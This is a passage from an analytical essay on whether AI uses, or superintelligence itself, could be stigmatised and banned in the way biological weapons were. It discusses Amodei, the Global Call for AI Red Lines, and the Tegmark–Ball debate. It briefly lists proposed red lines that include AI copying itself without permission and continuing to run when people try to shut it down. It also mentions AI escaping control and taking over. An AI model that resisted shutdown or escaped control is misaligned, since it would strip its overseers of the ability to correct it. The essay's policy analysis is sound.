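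Once democracies have set these limits for themselves, he wants them to use the precedent to build the taboo abroad. In some cases, he would treat large-scale surveillance with powerful AI, mass propaganda with powerful AI, and certain offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity.

Nixon followed a similar order, giving up germ weapons before he backed a treaty, but Amodei does not model this taboo on biological weapons. He instead cites the treaties against them as a precedent for governments cooperating to stop terrorists from making such weapons with AI. He is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but makes an exception here because even dictatorships do not want large bioterrorist attacks. The same reasoning counts against his taboo on repression, because dictatorships do want surveillance and propaganda.

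His own company, Anthropic, has shown that refusal is possible. According to the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, which run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), Anthropic risked a $200 million Pentagon contract in early 2026 by refusing to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. They also report that more than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their own firms to keep the same limits. Risking such a contract is stronger evidence of conviction than signing an open letter, but Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from announcing its drone command that September.

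### Exceptions for one's own side

Amodei's taboo would let democracies keep weapons that he fears in other hands, and exempting one's own side may weaken a taboo. Meselson had made a similar point about germ weapons, that a country making a weapon is badly placed to stop others from making it. In the 1970 dispute over toxins, which is an even closer parallel, he objected to exempting toxins made by chemists because it would be confusing to judge a toxin by who had made it instead of by what it was. Judging a drone army by its owner has the same flaw, and every government can describe its own drones as defensive.

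Other parts of the essay would make it harder to persuade others to accept the rule. Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips and wants democracies to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily. He also raises the possibility that people should no longer accept autocracy as a form of government. Beijing would have little reason to accept a taboo tied to these aims. Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, so the exception also suits his company.

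There is still a case for the exception. Without it, the rule would forbid Ukraine from using autonomous weapons against an invader who might ignore the rule. Unequal rules can also last. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from having them. Nearly every state belongs to the treaty, although many resent the arrangement.

The objection is strongest against Amodei's position on weapons. His proposal is closer to the Geneva Protocol than to the BWC, because it condemns some uses but leaves the weapons in place. Several governments built germ weapons under the Protocol. He is more even-handed on repression, since he would bind democracies too. But his rule on surveillance covers only what a government does at home, and he wants democratic intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within.

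### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call*'s organisers define a red line as a prohibition that holds in all circumstances, so it has no exception for friendly governments. They launched the appeal at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Tegmark and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban.

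The organisers offer examples without committing themselves to any of them. Some concern what people do with AI:

- giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons
- letting it kill without meaningful human control
- using it for mass surveillance and social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour
- passing it off as a human being
- making sexual images of children with it
- manipulating large populations through superhuman powers of persuasion

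Others concern what the systems themselves can do, such as copying or improving themselves without permission, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, attacking vital infrastructure, or continuing to run when people try to shut them down.

Some of these uses would be easier to stigmatize than others. Sexual images of children already disgust nearly everyone, whether a person or an AI makes them. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but neither was known to want otherwise, just as American generals had not wanted biological weapons. Mass surveillance would be harder to stigmatize. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against it in 2021. One of them was China, which Amodei describes as a high-tech surveillance state. The recommendation has not made the practice shameful enough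 for governments to stop it or even hide it.

The organisers cite the BWC for a narrower purpose than Tegmark's, which is to show that agreement is possible. They point out that governments negotiated both the BWC and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at the height of the Cold War, in spite of "mutual distrust and hostility". But relations between the superpowers were already thawing by 1972, when the BWC opened for signature. The United States had also given up its germ weapons by then, so signing required little of it, and the Soviet Union signed and then cheated. The BWC shows that rivals can agree on a text, but the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better example of a treaty that rivals keep. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. The organisers also want an independent body to check compliance with AI red lines.

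The appeal asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. The organisers themselves hoped only that a summit in India in February would endorse some first red lines, and that by December a UN resolution or a group of willing governments would open the way to treaty negotiations. Their account of the campaign's progress to mid-year lists six workshops in five countries and talks with diplomats from more than twenty, but no endorsement from the summit. On autonomous weapons, the Geneva conference has already put the date back to 2028. Governments are very unlikely to agree on the rest of the list in the last weeks of the year.

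## Could building superintelligent AI be stigmatized in the same way?

A ban on using AI for mass surveillance would leave companies free to build more powerful AI. Some campaigners want nobody to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* that in September 2026 Amodei proposed a ban on one use of AI. His company could obey that ban and keep developing better models. But Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that the leading companies are trying to build superintelligence. If so, a ban on superintelligence would prohibit something they are working to achieve.

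Like a ban on superintelligent AI, the BWC forbids making something, but biologists who gave up germ weapons could go on studying germs. AI researchers would have to give up what many of them regard as the point of their work. They expect superintelligence to cure diseases, not kill anyone, while their critics fear it would escape human control whatever its makers intended. Superintelligence also has no victims, because nobody has built it, whereas Japan had killed large numbers of people with germ weapons long before governments negotiated the BWC.

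### Who wants a stigma

In October 2025 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Shortly afterwards, in an interview for The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, he used human cloning as his model for how a profitable technology could be stopped. He said that scientists and the public discussed cloning in the 1970s and found it "just disgusting", and that it became "super stigmatized and eventually banned". He did not mention germ weapons, which he had used as his model for autonomous weapons six years earlier.

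The prohibition proposed in the statement is weaker than a taboo because it would end once there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The BWC has no clause that would lift its ban on biological weapons if scientists made them safe to handle.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller wants a much harsher stigma, with people condemning as evil those who lead, staff, fund or defend the industry, including its safety researchers. He wants people to shun them until they leave and tell the public what they saw. He expects the disgrace to drive away recruits and investors, then suppliers such as banks and chip sellers, and finally to produce laws. His precedents are the stigmas against poison gas after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s.

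Some people who share Miller's fear of extinction would condemn the work but not the person, because calling people evil ends any chance of persuading them. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the intended targets, said the tactic would not work. The history of germ weapons gives Miller little support either. Meselson succeeded by persuading officials, some of them his friends. Miller needs the disgrace to come before a ban, but germ weapons work seems to have become disgraceful for biologists mostly after it became illegal.

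Emilia Javorsky, a physician and colleague of Tegmark's, is the only one of these campaigners to build a case on the biological weapons ban. Her 2023 essay for Gizmodo (Javorsky, *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*) credits the BWC with pausing an arms race and letting biology develop at a responsible pace. She wants similar prohibitions, regulations and norms for AI, but she does not ask for stigma. She regards the stigma on nuclear power as a disaster. In her account, the public learned of the bomb first and then saw the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, so a safe source of energy became stigmatized. She wants early rules for AI partly to keep the same thing from happening to it.

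She gives the BWC too much credit, since the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme under the treaty, and the safety rules for medicines and laboratories have other origins. But her worry about taint applies to Miller's plan, which would punish a bank for lending to an AI company whatever the company was making.

Other campaigners use different models. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI, wants guardrails like those on nuclear arms, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In *Regulate or die!*, Honigsbaum (2026) likens the warnings about AI to the dispute over "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it.

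### Would anyone give up the profits?

Few armies wanted germ weapons, but AI attracts both armies and investors. Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that this makes restraint much harder than it was for any earlier weapon. His working paper treats AI development as a game in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all held back.

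Suppose five companies are each deciding whether to race to build superintelligent AI. A company that races gains 10, but it also creates a risk that makes every company, itself included, lose 3. Racing therefore leaves a company 7 better off whatever its rivals do, so all five race. Each then gains 10 and loses 15, ending up 5 worse off than if nobody had raced. A stigma could change the outcome if it made a racing company lose recruits, customers and investors worth more than 7 to it. If racing also brought admiration worth 2, those losses would have to exceed 9.

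Tegmark responds to the objection about profit by arguing that people have stopped lucrative technologies before. He used human cloning as an example, asking his interviewer to imagine how much money somebody could make from a million improved clones of him.

Tegmark's history of cloning gets the order of events roughly right but compresses the timeline. Biologists and theologians argued about human cloning in the 1970s, before anyone could clone an adult mammal, but most of the bans came after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996. The Council of Europe adopted a binding prohibition in 1998, and the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005. The US Congress debated a ban but never passed one, so stigma may have done more to prevent human cloning in the United States than Tegmark suggests.

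It is less clear that human cloning would be profitable. Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts, and a human clone would take two decades to grow up and would then own his or her earnings. Cloning continues where it is profitable, and companies sell cloned dogs and horses. People gave up human cloning when its gains were speculative, much as governments gave up biological weapons they did not much want.

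Miller replies that the gains from superintelligence are also speculative, and that stigma makes a product look less valuable to everyone. He has a point, but AI companies can make money without waiting for superintelligence, because each improvement along the way gives them something to sell. Human cloning offered no similar series of profitable steps.

Tegmark gives a better answer in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, where he debates Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan. Tegmark would let companies race to build controllable tools, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and would forbid only systems that nobody knows how to control. In the example above, if tools alone earned a company 8, it would have no reason to race for a net 7, and stigma would be unnecessary. Dasdan assumes that AI has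 no substitute, and therefore that a company or country that holds back falls behind for good.

Tegmark says much the same about armies. He distinguishes the race with China for power, which a country can win with controllable tools, from a "suicide race" to release something uncontrollable. He doubts that the Chinese Communist Party would let a company build a machine that might overthrow it. That is plausible, but a government also has to believe that the machine would be uncontrollable, and the people building it are the most likely to say it wouldn't be.

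### Honour or shame?

Governments hid their germ weapons. Dasdan argues that leadership in AI brings prestige, so a country that holds back looks weak instead of responsible.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "Whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", in the version quoted by *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026). *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also claimed a large lead over China, promised to encourage the technology and rejected global control of it. Trump was using "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so he may not have meant the kind of machine Tegmark fears. Even so, no president would describe biological weapons at the UN as a race to be won.

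Other leaders at the same assembly called for restraint, and Anthony Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute welcomed their calls. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, which Our World in Data later compared with other surveys, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Tegmark has cited a poll in which 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. But people can fear a technology, or want it to slow down, without despising those who work on it, and none of these figures shows how many parents would be ashamed of a daughter who joined an AI company.

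The clearest signs of shame come from inside the field. Bengio addressed his October 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved. Benton had left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. He says competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and he does not single out Anthropic or denounce his former colleagues.

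Tegmark thought that a secret germ weapons programme would struggle to find recruits. AI companies are far from having that problem, since Bengio is pleading with his own former students to leave them. His plea could backfire if only the people most worried about safety leave, because the companies would keep the staff who worry least. A stigma would have to reach ambitious engineers who do not already share Bengio's fears, and for now presidents and investors are telling them that their work is glorious.

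### What exactly would be forbidden?

Dean Ball, Tegmark's opponent in the debate, objected that a ban has to become a law that defines what it forbids. He imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up many sciences, including AI research, and could write code and reason about law better than anyone. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it would necessarily be dangerous, but a law against superintelligence might well ban it. AI has since moved quickly in the direction he described, so a definition that seemed futuristic when he spoke could soon cover ordinary products.

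Ball also worried that a ban would give one group a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. He reasoned that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a ban would have to exempt some approved group. He fears tyranny more than he fears AI escaping human control.

Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. Companies would have to satisfy independent experts that a powerful system would not, for example, help terrorists make germ weapons or overthrow the government. He said regulators already work this way when they require the designers of a nuclear reactor to show by calculation that it will melt down less than once in 10,000 years. He also cited thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, and wrongly said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The US regulator had refused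 to approve it, and most of the roughly 10,000 victims were born elsewhere. The true story supports his argument better, because a regulator blocked a dangerous drug that its makers thought was safe.

Ball answered that regulators usually check specific parts, such as the metal in a turbine blade, and cannot do the same for a system that does almost everything. He also expected threatened industries to use a licensing body to block useful AI because it would eliminate jobs. The two also disagree much more sharply about the size of the risk, and anyone who thinks it is as high as Tegmark does will tolerate a good deal of clumsy regulation. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at around 0.01 per cent, while Tegmark put the chance that humans would lose control if nobody regulated AI at above 90 per cent.

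Ball noticed that Tegmark, his opponent, had replaced a ban with a licence. Unlike the ban on germ weapons, a licence allows the product once it passes a test. People want their medicines tested, but few find an untested one abhorrent. Tegmark's standards may make better law than a ban, but they give people less to be disgusted by.

He said the statement was vague on purpose, because moral agreement comes first and experts then work out the details, as they did with child pornography, where somebody had to decide on an age limit. Many laws do begin this way, but everyone could already recognize the worst cases of child pornography, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. The word "superintelligence" is also becoming less useful for a campaign, now that Trump wants government documents to apply it to all AI.

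Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. A ban that covered only superintelligence might come too late, but including precursors invites Ball's objection, and in November the libertarian magazine *Reason* argued that the bill would criminalize today's AI.

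By then Casar was giving priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Because this would forbid an activity instead of a level of intelligence, lawmakers could write it without defining superintelligence. They would still have to decide how much help from AI is too much. Ball points out that engineers have always used computers to design better computers. Tegmark replies that humans took part in every round, and that progress could become explosive without them. For the ban to work, lawmakers would therefore have to specify what the humans must do. A company could satisfy a weak version by having employees approve changes they did not understand.

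### When the makers mean well

Under the BWC, whether a germ is banned depends on why someone holds it, which avoids the problem of definition. The same rule would be of little use for superintelligent AI. Ball suspects that no leading company would release a model it expected to overthrow the government, and he is probably right. Tegmark replies that the makers of thalidomide meant no harm either. If a machine can escape the control of people who only wanted to cure cancer, a rule about purposes would give no grounds for objecting to it before it escaped.

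Lawmakers could instead forbid anyone to pursue superintelligence as a goal, whatever the motive. That would catch companies that advertise the goal, but they could easily stop advertising it. Two laboratories could train identical models on identical chips, with one telling investors that it is building a superintelligence and the other saying that it is building a research assistant. The rule would punish the first for how it described its work.

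Gain-of-function research is a closer parallel than germ warfare. A virologist might make a flu virus spread more easily to prepare a vaccine, which is a peaceful purpose under the BWC, but an accident could still start a pandemic. Laboratories therefore follow safety rules that depend on how dangerous the organism is. Tegmark calls recursive self-improvement "digital gain-of-function research" and asks why only the biological kind has binding rules. Ball would rather control physical bottlenecks, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening could help stop someone who uses AI to make a virus, but it would do nothing about a system that escapes control by other means.

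A rule based on danger also changes who deserves shame. Someone who makes an anthrax bomb has chosen to make a weapon, while a researcher whose careful experiment goes wrong may have been reckless or merely mistaken. People usually judge these cases differently. Miller responds that AI researchers have heard the warnings and carry on for the money. This will sound fair to people who already believe the warnings, but Ball and many of the researchers don't believe them.

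### Could anyone hide it?

Dasdan considers AI development impossible to verify. He writes that developers can copy a model in moments and train one in secret, and that testing for a dangerous ability may require building the system the rules forbid. By contrast, he lists biological weapons as "observable" because they need facilities.

A government would find it much harder to hide a data centre used to train the most advanced AI than a germ weapons plant, which can pass for a vaccine factory. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and defectors exposed the Soviet programme, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The data centres that train the most advanced AI are enormous, and the largest draw hundreds of megawatts. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment, and a power company knows how much electricity it sells them.

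Seeing a data center from outside doesn't show what it is being used for, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Inspectors would have to go inside and examine records of what the machines were doing. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. Under the first START treaty, which took effect in 1994, American and Russian inspectors could stay at certain sites around the clock and check every vehicle big enough to hold an item that the treaty limited. AI companies would object that inspectors might learn their trade secrets, a concern the United States also raised when it rejected inspections under the BWC. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept more openness if those governments think the danger is greater. Even then, the arrangement could collapse, as Russia showed when it halted inspections under a later nuclear treaty in 2022.

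Stigma could help expose secret AI projects. Miller hopes that neighbours and colleagues would report them as they would report human trafficking. But a project that relied on AI for most of its research would employ fewer people who might report it.

Open-weight models weaken the case for watching data centres. Their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, and others can then modify it with far less computing power than it took to create. Training is also getting cheaper. Dasdan cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 matched leading models' reasoning at a small fraction of the usual training cost. Inspectors at the largest sites could still detect the next big training run if it needed a large site, but they could do nothing about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.
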